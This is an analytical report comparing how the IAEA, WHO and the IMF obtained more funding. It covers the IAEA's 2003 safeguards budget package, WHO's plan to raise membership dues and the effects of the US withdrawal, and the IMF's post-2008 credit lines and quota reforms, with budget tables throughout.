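The IAEA's members had already begun to find ways around the budget ceiling. The agency used a cash surplus from 1999 to fund a special appropriation for safeguards equipment in the 2002 budget. For 2004–2005, the secretariat asked for an increase above inflation.

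In March 2003 the Board set up a working group to negotiate the budget, chaired by the ambassadors of Peru and Australia. Spain's ambassador later replaced Australia's. According to the IAEA's *Report to the Board of Governors by the Co-Chairmen* (2003), the co-chairmen concluded that members would not agree on the budget unless they settled other disputes at the same time. The Board approved the resulting package on 18 July, so late that it had to suspend its own deadline for sending budget papers to the General Conference.

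The package raised the regular budget of $245.0 million by 6.1% in 2004 and by 10.2% in 2007. The increases below are relative to 2003, in millions of dollars at 2003 prices.

| Programme | Requested for 2004 | Agreed for 2004 | Agreed for 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (almost all safeguards) | 19.2 | 11.1 | 19.4 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Nuclear power, fuel and science | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
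| Nuclear techniques for health, farming and the environment | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Information services | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Managing technical cooperation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Policy and administration | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 27.1 | 15.0 | 25.1 |

Members gave verification 58% of the increase the secretariat requested for 2004. The secretariat had requested a larger increase for 2005, $21.5 million, and verification would receive 90% of that by 2007. Because of the delay, verification would receive $21.3 million less over the four years than if the 2005 request had also applied in 2006 and 2007. That shortfall is about as large as one year's requested increase.

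GAO reports that a State Department analysis put the need for safeguards at around $30 million, $10.6 million more than members agreed to. The secretariat's request for the whole agency in 2005 was also about $30 million, so the analysis may have covered more than safeguards.

One-for-one matching did not happen. Other programmes got $5.7 million by 2007, about 29 cents for every dollar that went to verification. The programme for health, farming and the environment, which is particularly useful to developing countries, did well and would get everything the secretariat had requested for 2005. Nuclear safety and security got less than half. Developing countries also won several concessions outside the regular budget:

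- Many of them paid a reduced share of the safeguards dues. The General Conference had decided in 2000 to begin ending this discount in 2004, and the package put that off until 2006 for some countries and 2008 for the rest.
- Countries that received technical cooperation did not have to pay their usual charge towards its cost in 2004, while the Board considered whether to abolish the charge.
- From 2005, members would take changes in the regular budget into account when they set the target for voluntary contributions to technical cooperation.
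- The secretariat promised to look harder for donors to technical cooperation projects that the Board had approved but nobody had funded.
- Countries with arrears could pay them off over ten years instead of five.

The large contributors got a four-year phase-in, a review of whether safeguards were cost-effective, and a second decision before the increases for 2006 and 2007 took effect. By 2007, the package added roughly $7 million a year to United States dues, less than half of the $17 million the country had given voluntarily in 1997.

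The increase seems to have lasted. The verification budget planned for 2007 was worth roughly €113 million in 2009 prices, at the exchange rate in the 2003 package. World Nuclear News reported in 2009 that safeguards checks cost about €121 million a year, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same work.

The IAEA still needed donors after its budget grew. Agency officials told GAO that the larger budget would meet 70% of their equipment needs and the United States would cover almost all of the rest. The 2004–2005 budget left out nearly 11% of the cost of safeguarding material in countries that already had agreements. Some instruments at the agency's laboratory went unused for up to a year because spare parts depended on voluntary contributions. The IAEA said it had since moved all essential equipment needs into its budget.

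### What caused the increase

The discoveries in Iraq had created much of the agency's new work, but members adopted a dozen annual budgets afterward without lifting the ceiling on spending. If the discoveries alone had been enough to persuade members to lift it, they would probably have done so in 1997, when the Board approved the protocol and the agency warned that it was short of money.

The timing of the July 2003 budget increase fits two later crises better than the 1991 discoveries in Iraq. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The Board discussed both Iran and the budget at its June meeting, during which the agency's spokeswoman told RFE/RL (2003) that without about $30 million more, the IAEA could not carry out credible safeguards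 for much longer. When the Board agreed to the increase in July, ElBaradei called North Korea the most immediate and serious threat to the non-proliferation regime, according to the IAEA.

But the request predated both crises. In July 2002, *The Agency's Budget Update for 2003* (IAEA, 2002) cited a "pressing need" for more money in 2004–2005. ElBaradei had made a similar case in 1998. In July 2003, he described the new budget as the first in a decade and a half to reflect "real needs", according to the IAEA's *Statement to the Board of Governors*. The slow phase-in also looks more like an attempt to clear a backlog than a response to an emergency.

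American policy was the main thing that changed between the warnings of the late 1990s and the deal. The State Department was still defending zero real growth at the IAEA in 1998, but by January 2003 it was lobbying against it. *Nigeria Unlikely to Offer Substantial Support for IAEA Budget Increase*, a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Abuja, records that on 24 January an American diplomat delivered a letter about the increase from Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state. The Nigerian official who received it was noncommittal. The United States probably sent similar letters to other governments, since Nigeria's support alone would not have settled the matter.

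Congress had also treated the IAEA as an exception. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that lawmakers exempted the agency when they cut the US share of other UN organizations' budgets to 22% in 1999. A 2002 law then called for contributions that matched the importance of the agency's mission. The State Department later told GAO that it still favoured restricted budgets for international organizations but made exceptions for security reasons.

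American pressure is therefore the best explanation for why the rise came in 2003, though it would have achieved little without the concessions to developing countries. Iran and North Korea probably made other governments easier to persuade. Washington's own change of mind is harder to explain. It may have been due to the two crises, the attacks of September 2001, or impatience with paying for so much of the work voluntarily. There is some support for the last explanation, since the department complained in its letter to GAO that the IAEA had become "excessively dependent" on voluntary contributions.

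### Safeguards money in 2025 and 2026

The regular budget for verification is €171.4 million in 2026, the same as in 2025. Euro-area prices have risen by a little over 40% since 2009, so this is worth about the same as the €121 million budgeted in 2009. The 2026 figure also includes €13.5 million for shared services, such as administration, that the 2009 figure may leave out. On this evidence, members have not repeated the real increase of 2003, even though the IAEA says it now safeguards a record amount of nuclear material.

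The 2025 budget kept up with prices, according to the IAEA, but the 2026 and 2027 budgets do not. Without the 3.8% annual adjustment that the secretariat had proposed, verification loses about €6.5 million in 2026 and €13 million in 2027. The verification budget will buy roughly 7% less in 2027 than in 2025.

Donors would have to cover another €51.3 million of verification work in 2026, with €40.2 million for operations and €11.1 million for capital projects. That is 23% of what the agency wants to spend on verification. In 1997, the year with the highest American donations in GAO's table, extrabudgetary funds made up 20% of the safeguards budget. The dependence on donors that the 2003 package was meant to reduce has largely returned, and it may be harder to manage now because the €51.3 million is only what the agency hopes to raise.

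These freezes came during another crisis over Iran. In June 2025 military attacks damaged several of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency published its frozen budget the following month. In September the Director General and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, and by November Iran had let inspectors into almost all the undamaged facilities around Tehran. Iran had still not reported on the damaged facilities or the nuclear material in them, according to the IAEA (2025).

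A crisis over Iran evidently does not guarantee a larger budget, which somewhat supports the American explanation for 2003. But the two cases differ in other ways, since the attacks left inspectors with fewer places to visit, at least for a time, and many governments were already cutting their funding for international organizations.

Members disagree more about who should benefit when the freeze ends than about its effects. In May 2026 the EU warned that repeated zero nominal growth meant real cuts and could not go on indefinitely. The developing countries had already said in February that the missing price adjustment must not become a precedent. G-77 and China (2026) also restated their old condition that the target for technical cooperation, €98 million for 2027, should change in step with the regular budget.

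## WHO's 2022 decision to raise membership dues

In May 2022 WHO's members agreed to aim to more than double their dues, a far larger increase than the IAEA's members had accepted in 2003. They have since approved the first two increases, each of 20%. But the United States has withdrawn from WHO without settling its bills for 2024 and 2025, and the remaining members' dues for 2026 total less than WHO charged all its members in 2025.

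### How dues fell to 16%

In the 1970s, dues paid for most of WHO's work. Members then held them nearly flat while voluntary contributions grew, and voluntary contributions overtook dues around 1990. Members owed $956.9 million in dues for each of the two-year periods 2020–2021 and 2022–2023. Between those periods, the base budget, which covers WHO's core programmes but not polio eradication or emergency appeals, rose from $3.77 billion to $4.36 billion, according to Peoples Dispatch's *Sustainably financing the World Health Organization*. The share of the base budget that dues could cover therefore fell from 25% to 22%.

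The better-known figure of 16% is lower because it compares dues with the whole programme budget for 2020–2021, including polio and emergencies.

Members had agreed to only a small increase in dues after the West African Ebola epidemic. In May 2016 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all members, enlarged WHO's budget to create a new emergencies programme. This let WHO spend more but did not supply the money. That October the Director-General, Margaret Chan, was still telling donors that the funding gaps were "substantial", according to WHO's *Opening remarks at the 2016 financing dialogue* (2016). Chan then asked for a 10% rise in dues for 2018–2019. Members agreed to 3%, or about $28 million over two years, which probably didn't cover inflation since the previous budget.

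### From COVID-19 to the compromise

In January 2021, a year after WHO declared COVID-19 a global emergency, its 34-member Executive Board set up the Sustainable Financing Working Group. Björn Kümmel of Germany's health ministry chaired it. Germany was one of the largest voluntary donors, so it stood to gain if other countries covered more of WHO's costs through dues.

Four months later the Independent Panel, an expert group reviewing the response to the pandemic, recommended raising dues to two-thirds of the base budget. Dues for 2022–2023 would then have been about $2.9 billion, three times what members were paying.

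The working group settled on less, and did not reach agreement until its seventh meeting, in April 2022. US officials had doubted that WHO could handle future threats and preferred a separate fund controlled by donors, close to what the Pandemic Fund became. Other governments had run up large debts during the pandemic. The agreed text, in WHO's *Sustainable financing* (2022), acknowledges that many members faced "severe financial challenges" and makes governance reform a condition of any increase.

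On 24 May 2022 the Assembly adopted the group's recommendations in full. Members would aim to raise dues to 50% of the base budget by 2028–2029, or by 2030–2031 at the latest. The decision came almost 28 months after the emergency declaration, and members first owed the higher dues in January 2024, four years after the declaration.

The decision does not require members to pay more. The 50% figure is an "aspiration", and members have to approve each increase separately as part of a two-year budget. WHO had to present a reform plan along with the first increase. Before agreeing to later ones, members assess its progress in areas such as budgeting and accountability.

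This lets governments stop paying for an organization that won't reform. It also gives governments that simply don't want to pay more a respectable reason to object.

### A fixed target

The decision sets the target for membership dues at 50% of the 2022–2023 base budget as members first approved it in 2021. That budget was $4,364 million, so the target is a fixed $2,182 million for each two-year period. PAHO's *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO* (2022), an announcement on the website of WHO's regional office for the Americas, describes the target as 50% of WHO's core budget, which could be read as half of the budget in 2030.

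The working group included an illustrative schedule. WHO is now following a slower one, with a 20% increase in each budget. The slower schedule below assumes that members approve every remaining step and stop at the target. Both schedules include the American share, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Budget | Dues in the 2022 illustration | Share of the fixed base | Dues with 20% steps | Share of the fixed base |
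|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 957 | 22% | 957 | 22% |
| 2024–2025 | 1,148 | 26% | 1,148 | 26% |
| 2026–2027 | 1,550 | 36% | 1,378 | 32% |
| 2028–2029 | 2,182 | 50% | 1,653 | 38% |
| 2030–2031 | | | 1,984 | 45% |
| 2032–2033 | | | 2,182 | 50% |

Fixing the base let members know the eventual cost, but it also meant that the target would not rise with the budget. Three days after the decision, the same Assembly added $604.4 million to the 2022–2023 base budget, bringing it to $4,968.4 million, according to WHO's *修订 2022-2023年规划预算* (2022). Half of the enlarged budget would be $2,484 million, but the target stayed at $2,182 million, or 44% of it.

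Inflation further reduces the value of the promised amount. If prices rise by 3% a year, $2,182 million in 2030–2031 will buy what about $1,720 million bought in 2022–2023, or 39% of the original base budget.

But the fixed base also protects WHO, because members can't reach the target by cutting the budget. Suppose dues cover $1 billion of an organization's $4 billion budget. If members promised to raise that share from 25% to 50% without fixing the base, they could keep their promise by halving the budget to $2 billion. The organization would get no more from dues and have much less money overall.

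Something similar but less extreme happened when members cut WHO's budget for 2026–2027. The shares below use the bills in WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025), doubled to cover two years. They differ slightly from the schedule above.

| Dues for 2026–2027 as a share of | With the United States ($1,386 million) | Without the United States ($1,075 million) |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed budget, $5.3 billion | 26% | 20% |
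| The approved budget, $4.2 billion | 33% | 26% |
| The fixed base, $4.364 billion | 32% | 25% |

Cutting the budget raised the share covered by the remaining members' dues from 20% to 26%, even though no member paid more. The cut did not change their dues as a share of the fixed base.

Published figures for WHO's progress often mix these measures. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who succeeded Chan as Director-General in 2017, said in January 2026 that dues had started at 14%, which must be a share of the whole budget. They started at 22% when measured as the decision requires. The journalist Stefan Anderson reported that dues would make up 40% of the base budget for 2026–2027, but the share is at most 33% according to WHO's tables.

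### Two rises and China's bill

Members approved the first 20% rise in May 2023, along with a total budget of $6.83 billion for 2024–2025, according to WHO's *Seventy-sixth World Health Assembly* (2023). The rise increased members' combined dues by about $96 million a year, including the American share.

For 2026–2027, WHO asked for another 20% increase, well below the 35% in the working group's illustration. China still objected. In February 2025, its representative told the Executive Board that members lacked clear information about the amounts, and asked for alternatives as low as 5% (Anderson, 2025, *WHO Faces China Pushback on Member State Fee Increase*). The complaint about information was reasonable, since WHO's draft bills for each country are dated four days after that meeting.

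China cared about the decision because its share of WHO's dues rose from 15.3% to 20.0% just as the general increase was due. The new United Nations scale gave it a larger share because its economy had grown.

| China's annual bill | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2025 | $87.6 million |
| 2026, with the new scale only | $114.9 million |
| 2026, with the new scale and a 5% rise | $120.6 million |
| 2026, with the new scale and a 20% rise | $137.8 million |

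China faced a 57% increase in its dues, but more than half of that came from a change in the scale of assessments, which sets each member's share. Holding the general rise to 5% would have saved China about $17 million a year.

The new scale made the rise much easier for some other large payers. Japan's bill went up by only 3.5%, and Brazil's fell by 16%. The increase in China's bill accounted for $50.2 million, or 56%, of the $89.6 million a year that the rise would bring in from members other than the United States.

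Chile and Peru also voiced concern about the cost, citing economic difficulties at home. Chile's dues were set to rise by about $165,000 a year and Peru's by about $63,000. These sums are too small to strain either country's finances, so their governments may have been more concerned about later increases or the principle of raising dues.

When the Board returned to the subject the following Monday, China was one of only two states opposing the rise, according to Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. Senegal spoke in favour for the 47 members of WHO's African region, and many European governments also supported it. The rise would cost most African members little. Ethiopia, which spoke in favour, would pay about $11,500 more a year. European governments faced larger increases, with Germany's bill due to grow by $4.1 million and France's by $1.8 million.

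The Assembly approved the increase in May 2025 without objection. Anderson (2025), in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*, attributes this to a shared recognition that WHO's survival was at risk. Some members had asked for better tracking of WHO's spending, and others thought the cuts to regional offices were unfair.

China also promised WHO $500 million over five years. Anderson reported that it was unclear whether this included the increase in China's dues. That increase comes to about $250 million over five years, so up to half of the promise may have been money China would owe anyway.

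### The American withdrawal

President Trump gave WHO a year's notice of withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025, which set the departure for 22 January 2026. WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving, but the United States reserved the right to withdraw when it joined in 1948, provided that it gave a year's notice and met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. Tedros accepts that the United States gave notice but says it has not paid, according to Dawn's *Departing US still owes money, says WHO chief*.

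Other members have been reluctant to confront Washington. At the Board's meeting in February 2026, only Israel commented on the American exit, and the Board left the matter to the Assembly (Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026)). In May the Assembly agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues for 2024–2025 was still unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. The threat is unlikely to sway the US government, which thinks it has already left WHO.

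WHO planned for the loss with what it called the "78% model". It calculated each member's dues as if the United States were still a member, then subtracted the American 22% from the money it expected to receive. Dividing that share among the other members would have raised their bills by another 28% (1 ÷ 0.78). Combined with the 20% rise, the average increase would have been 54%, which members would almost certainly have refused.

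The effect on WHO's assessed income depends on which members each year's total includes:

| Annual dues | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the United States in both years | $578.1 million | $693.0 million | +$114.8 million (+20%) |
| Without the United States in either year | $447.8 million | $537.4 million | +$89.6 million (+20%) |
| With the United States in 2025 only | $578.1 million | $537.4 million | −$40.8 million (−7%) |

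The last row gives the net effect of the dues increase and the US withdrawal on what WHO could bill and expect to collect. The middle row is closer to the cash WHO received, because the United States had not paid its 2025 dues either.

After two increases of 20%, the dues that WHO can expect to collect are worth about the same, after inflation, as before the first increase. In 2022–2023, all members, including the United States, owed about $478 million a year. The $537.4 million expected for 2026 is 12% more, but US consumer prices have risen by roughly a tenth since then.

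Most of what WHO lost was voluntary contributions, not dues. It had expected about $900 million from the United States for 2024–2025, of which about $260 million was dues. The second dues increase brings in about $179 million from the other members over two years, a fifth of the expected American total.

### Budget cuts and job losses

The Board reduced WHO's proposed base budget for 2026–2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.9 billion in February 2025, and the Assembly approved $4.2 billion in May. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* mentions the $4.2 billion alongside a 2024–2025 budget of $6.8 billion, but the larger figure also covers work such as polio eradication and emergency appeals. With that work included, the 2026–2027 total is $6.2 billion, about 9% less than in 2024–2025.

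In May 2025, estimates of the funding gap in the smaller budget ranged from $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion, more than a third of the base budget. By late January 2026, WHO had secured 85% of the money and was $660 million short, according to WHO (2026).

Funding varies widely between programmes, which the average does not show. Most voluntary contributions are still earmarked, and only 4.1% came without conditions in 2022–2023. Mishra (2026) reports in *Global health systems ‘at risk’ as funding cuts bite, warns WHO* that Tedros warned of "pockets of poverty". Emergency preparedness is one of the underfunded areas, even though a pandemic persuaded members to raise dues.

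Tedros told a committee of the Board in January 2026 that without the higher dues, WHO would have had to dismiss about 3,000 people. It dismissed 1,241, and another 1,162 retired or left, or were about to. He credited the higher dues with saving about 600 posts. He had reason to stress the benefits of a policy he wanted members to continue, but the figure is plausible. Dividing $89.6 million a year by 600 gives about $149,000 per post, a believable cost for salary and benefits at an international organization. At that cost, nearly all of the increase would have gone to keeping existing staff.

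Higher dues may not increase WHO's total income even when every member pays, because a government can cut its voluntary contributions by the same amount. Tedros has said that the reform is "not about more money" but about funding that WHO can predict and control.

Germany's plans for 2027 show how this could happen. Sassmannshausen reports that Germany's dues are set to rise slightly just as the government plans to cut its voluntary funding. The higher dues probably didn't cause the cut, because Germany is reducing its spending on global health in general. WHO would still gain some freedom to set its own priorities.

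The working group had also suggested a replenishment, in which WHO would ask all its donors for several years of funding at once. WHO tried this with an "investment round" for 2025–2028. By February 2025 the round had secured $1.7 billion in new commitments, less than half of its target. It did little to reduce WHO's dependence on a few donors, since European governments had provided more than three-quarters of the new funding. China contributed $20 million.

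Dues also leave WHO heavily dependent on large contributors. Now that the United States has left, China owes about 26% of the dues that WHO expects to collect, more than the American share used to be, so a late Chinese payment would hurt WHO badly.

### The next rise and the next Director-General

Members are due to vote on the third increase in May 2027, for the 2028–2029 budget. WHO (2026) calls the Executive Board's meeting in January and February crucial to that vote. Another 20% increase would add about $107 million a year without the United States, including almost $28 million from China at its current rate. Members would vote on the last two increases in 2029 and 2031. The final increase would take effect in 2032–2033, so the schedule is already one budget cycle behind the latest date that members set in 2022.

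WHO would still be short of money if it reached the target on that schedule. The $2,182 million includes the American 22%, and the other members' share is only about $1,700 million, or 39% of the fixed base. To supply the full amount by 2032–2033, they would have to accept three increases of about 27% each, instead of the two of 20% and a last one of 10% that the current schedule requires. Members have shown no sign of wanting to raise dues faster.

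The Assembly that votes on the third increase will also choose Tedros's successor. Seven candidates answered questions from governments at a forum in Geneva that ended on 19 November 2026, and the Board will draw up a shortlist in January. Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *As WHO Director-General Forum Closes, Contenders Pitch Banks, Science And Discipline* that the candidates disagreed about how to fund WHO.

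Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and a former banker, has been the most specific about money. He told AFP that countries must pay more, but that WHO should also spend larger amounts on fewer projects instead of trying to replace lost funding (The Jakarta Post, *Countries must pay more towards WHO*, 2026). At the forum, he promised to review more than 3,000 WHO resolutions with members to decide which matter most. He also wants WHO to help health ministers get financing from development banks, and said that over $8.7 billion had been raised for Indonesia.

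That could help countries a great deal but do little for WHO's finances. A development bank's loan to a health ministry pays for clinics and equipment, while WHO still has to pay the staff who advise the ministry. Sadikin's plan to do fewer things would help WHO directly, but members passed those 3,000 resolutions and may each want to keep different ones.

Hanan Balkhy of Saudi Arabia, who runs WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, emphasized measurable results, accountable leadership and helping countries become self-reliant. These priorities fit the conditions members attached to higher dues in 2022. María Neira of Spain focused on preventing disease, particularly through action on climate change, and on persuading other parts of government to help.

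Tedros will still be in office when members vote on the third increase in May 2027, so the result will depend mainly on his record. The winner of the election to succeed him takes over that August and will have to ask for the last two increases.

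## IMF lending resources after 2009 and the delayed quota reform

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, governments took less than seven months to promise the IMF an extra $500 billion. By comparison, WHO's members took four years after COVID-19 to start owing higher dues. Governments could promise the IMF so much because they were lending the money. They also agreed to double the IMF's permanent capital, but the increase did not take effect until January 2016.

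### Why lending to the IMF costs so little

The IMF (2025) compares itself to a credit union. A new member pays a quarter of its quota in one of five major currencies and the rest in its own, often as a promissory note, an IOU that the IMF can call in. The IMF lends only the money of members with strong economies. When asked, these members hand over dollars, euros or another major currency and receive an interest-bearing claim on the IMF for the same amount. They can cash in the claim if they later run short of foreign currency.

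Members can therefore count the claim as part of their foreign exchange reserves, as the IMF officials Kozack and Lauwers (2025) point out in *How the IMF Finances Itself and Why it Matters*. For example, a country with $50 billion in reserves might join the IMF with an $8 billion quota and later offer the IMF a $10 billion credit line. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Step | Foreign currency | Claim on the IMF | Total reserves | Promised but not yet called |
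|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Pays a quarter of its quota | 48 | 2 | 50 | 6 |
| IMF lends $3 billion of the rest | 45 | 5 | 50 | 3 |
| Country signs the credit line | 45 | 5 | 50 | 13 |
| IMF draws $1 billion of it | 44 | 6 | 50 | 12 |
| Borrowers repay everything | 48 | 2 | 50 | 16 |

The country's total reserves never change. Signing the credit line is the largest promise in the table, and it moves no money at all.

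For each loan it makes, the IMF owes a matching debt to the members that supplied the money. Borrowers pay the interest rate that those members receive plus a margin of about half a percentage point. In 2024 some 50 creditor countries received about $5 billion in interest.

Lending still carries some risk, because a government without spare reserves has to borrow the money first, and a borrower could fail to repay. But Kozack and Lauwers report that the IMF has never lost money on a loan, and its members share the cost when a borrower falls behind on interest.

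### Quotas, credit lines and Special Drawing Rights

Quotas are the permanent part of the IMF's resources. The other two sources of money for its ordinary lending are promises of credit:

- The New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) are a standing set of credit lines from a group of members. After the enlargement that followed the 2008 crisis, the IMF could use them only after activating them for up to six months at a time. This needed the consent of participants with 85% of the credit, according to the IMF (2012).
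- Bilateral loans are separate agreements with individual governments or central banks. The IMF (2018) calls them its third line of defence, after quotas and the NAB.

Special Drawing Rights (SDRs) are reserve assets that the IMF creates and distributes to its members in proportion to their quotas. A member can exchange them for another member's currency, but distributing them does not increase what the IMF can lend. The IMF also keeps its accounts in SDRs, each worth about $1.56 in September 2009.

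At the London summit in 2009, G20 leaders promised to treble the IMF's resources to $750 billion and to support a new $250 billion allocation of SDRs. According to the G20's *Declaration on Delivering Resources through the International Financial Institutions* (2009), only $100 billion of that allocation would go directly to emerging and developing countries. The other $150 billion would go to richer members, most of which were less likely to need it.

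### From Lehman to the enlarged credit lines

The table includes the permanent increase in quotas, so that its timing can be compared with that of the credit lines.

| Date | Step | Time since Lehman's collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2008 | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy | |
| November 2008 | Japan offers to lend up to $100 billion | 2 months |
| 13 February 2009 | Japan signs the loan agreement | 5 months |
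| 2 April 2009 | G20 leaders promise to treble resources | Over 6 months |
| 28 July 2009 | IMF first draws on bilateral loans | 10 months |
| 12 April 2010 | IMF's Executive Board approves a tenfold larger NAB | 19 months |
| 15 December 2010 | Board of Governors approves the doubling of quotas | 27 months |
| 11 March 2011 | Enlarged NAB takes effect | 30 months |
| 26 January 2016 | Quota reform takes effect | 7 years and 4 months |

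Japan's prime minister made the offer in the run-up to the G20 leaders' meeting of November 2008, according to the IMF's *Borrowing Agreement with the Government of Japan* (2009). The commitment initially lasted one year, and the IMF could extend it to five. Japan would earn interest only on what the IMF drew, at a rate then set at 0.62% (IMF, 2009).

An IMF notice in vLex's *In Brief* gave the Fund's lendable resources as about $200 billion before Japan's loan. The Fund had also committed about $50 billion to countries hit by the crisis, which probably explains why the G20 used a baseline of $250 billion. The promised increase was 200% of that baseline, far larger than any increase members have offered the IAEA or WHO.

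Governments had already promised a large part of this money before the London summit, which gets much of the credit for it. The leaders wanted $250 billion in bilateral loans immediately. Japan had signed an agreement in February to lend $100 billion, and in March the European Union had offered up to €75 billion, then worth about $100 billion, so about $50 billion was still needed. The summit's larger contribution was the agreement to fold the bilateral loans into an NAB enlarged by up to $500 billion. That increase includes the $250 billion, so adding the two sums would count the bilateral loans twice.

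The pledged loans took time to become signed agreements. By 1 September 2009, almost a year after Lehman's collapse, the IMF had agreements with Japan, Norway, Canada and the United Kingdom (IMF 2009). Japan's $100 billion and the United Kingdom's loan of about $15.5 billion together made up a little under half of the promised $250 billion.

The IMF used very little of the promised money at first. On 28 July 2009 it drew SDR 1.287 billion from Japan and much smaller sums from Canada and Norway (IMF 2009). The three drawings came to about $2.3 billion, and Japan's part was only 2% of what it had promised. The IMF still had quota money of its own to lend, so a cash lag of ten months doesn't mean that the lenders were slow to pay.

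The NAB needed more negotiation because many governments had to agree to the same rules. The IMF had used the original NAB only once, for a loan to Brazil, according to RTTNews' *IMF to expand credit arrangements to 600 bln*. The expanded NAB raised the total from SDR 34 billion to SDR 367.5 billion, about $581 billion at activation (IMF, 2011). The United States raised its credit line from SDR 6.6 billion to SDR 69.1 billion, and China joined with SDR 31.2 billion (IMF, 2015).

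The amounts countries committed to the enlarged NAB gave them power over how the IMF used the money. The United States committed almost 19% of the total, enough to block the NAB's activation. Brazil, China, India and Russia committed a combined 15.6%, so they could also block it if they voted together. The large emerging economies therefore had some influence years before they received more votes in the IMF.

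By late 2011 the IMF had drawn SDR 6.8 billion from the NAB, less than 2% of the total, according to an IMF statement reposted by herramientaswfc. In early 2009 the managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, had wanted more resources partly as a precaution and partly for reassurance. Even unused, a large credit line may discourage investors from fleeing a country because they know the IMF could help it. This is plausible but hard to prove, since central banks and governments were also taking many other measures to calm markets.

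### The doubling of quotas

In December 2010 the IMF's governors, mostly finance ministers and heads of central banks, agreed to double quotas from about SDR 238 billion to SDR 477 billion and to move more than six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing countries whose shares were too small for the size of their economies. China's share would rise from 4.0% to 6.4%, making it the third-largest member. The package included an amendment to the IMF's founding treaty, under which members would elect the whole Executive Board instead of letting the five largest members appoint their own directors.

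The United States could block the quota increase. The increase itself needed the consent of members with only 70% of quotas, but the governors had made it depend on the amendment, which needed 85% of the votes. The United States had almost 17%, and its government could not accept the amendment without the approval of Congress.

Congress had approved the credit line quickly, authorizing up to about $100 billion for the NAB in June 2009, less than three months after the London summit. But Democrats controlled both chambers then, and Republicans won the House of Representatives in November 2010. The Obama administration was also responsible for more than two years of the delay, because it did not formally request the quota reform until 2013.

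Republican opponents worried about the risk to taxpayers and about losing influence to China and other rising powers. They also disliked an exception the IMF made in 2010 so that it could lend Greece a very large sum, even though it was not confident that Greece could repay its debts. In March 2014 supporters tried to attach the reform to an aid bill for Ukraine, but the Senate dropped the reform to get the bill through the House.

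The objection about money was weak, because the United States would add about SDR 41 billion to its quota and cut its NAB credit line by the same amount, leaving its total commitment unchanged. It would also keep its veto, since its voting share would fall only slightly, to about 16.5%. Opponents could fairly reply that the change did give up some control, because a quota is permanent while the NAB has to be renewed. The complaint about Greece had more substance, and Congress eventually won a concession on it.

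Congress approved the reform as part of a large spending law on 18 December 2015. The law required the administration to seek an end to the Greek exception, and the IMF's Executive Board ended it the following month. China's new Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which many American allies joined in 2015, probably also helped the reform pass. Supporters could cite it to argue that emerging economies would build their own institutions if they could not get more say in the existing ones. The quota reform took effect on 26 January 2016, and members could then pay their increases.

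The decision on the first credit, a loan from Japan, came 5 months after Lehman's collapse, and the decision on the quota increase came 27 months after it. The gap in implementation time was much larger. The IMF drew on Japan's loan less than six months after signing it, whereas the quota increase took another 61 months to come into force.

The delay barely reduced the IMF's ability to lend. The larger NAB was already in place, and from 2012 governments added new bilateral loans, which reached $360 billion by October 2016. Once the quotas had doubled, the IMF cut the NAB from about $500 billion to $250 billion, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Who pays for the Fund and the Bank* (2017). Much of the quota increase therefore replaced borrowed money. The delay mainly hurt emerging economies, which had lent to the IMF but waited five years for the votes they had been promised.

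The extra lending capacity has lasted, even though much of it began as temporary loans. The IMF could lend about $1 trillion in 2018, four times the $250 billion it had before the G20 increase. US consumer prices rose by less than a fifth between 2009 and 2018, so nearly all of that growth was real.

### The IMF's own budget

The IMF pays for its staff and offices out of the income it earns on loans and investments, not out of its lending resources, so it charges its members no annual dues. In April 2025 the Executive Board authorized a net administrative budget of $1,552 million for the financial year 2026, according to the IMF. That is about $1.60 for every $1,000 the Fund can lend.

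Until it began reforming its sources of income in 2008, the IMF depended heavily on interest from borrowers. In the calm years before the crisis, few countries borrowed and several large debtors repaid early. The Fund was running out of income, so in spring 2008 it set out to cut about 380 jobs, more than a tenth of its staff, and save about $100 million a year. More people volunteered to leave than the plan required. Lehman Brothers collapsed a few months later, and the IMF soon had to recruit again, partly on temporary contracts, to handle many new loans.

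Members also let the IMF sell some of its gold and invest the profits, which made its running costs less dependent on lending. But they did not use the crisis to permanently enlarge the organization. Kozack and Lauwers report that the administrative budget, adjusted for inflation, is about the same as it was 20 years ago. COVID-19 brought another temporary increase, which the IMF was still unwinding in the 2026 budget. Departments would have slightly less to spend that year, despite a small permanent addition for cybersecurity.

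The IMF's administrative budget is therefore the better comparison for an agency that employs inspectors or doctors. Governments trebled the Fund's lending resources but gave it only temporary help with its workload. The US Treasury is still pressing for restraint. In October 2026 its secretary, Scott Bessent, called on the IMF and the World Bank to freeze or reduce their executive boards' budgets and salaries, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

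### The quota increase agreed in 2023

IMF members agreed to another quota increase in December 2023, this time of 50%. Governors with nearly 93% of the votes supported it, and the IMF expected it to take effect by 15 November 2024, as Shalal reported for Reuters. It would raise quotas from SDR 476.4 billion to SDR 715.7 billion (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*).

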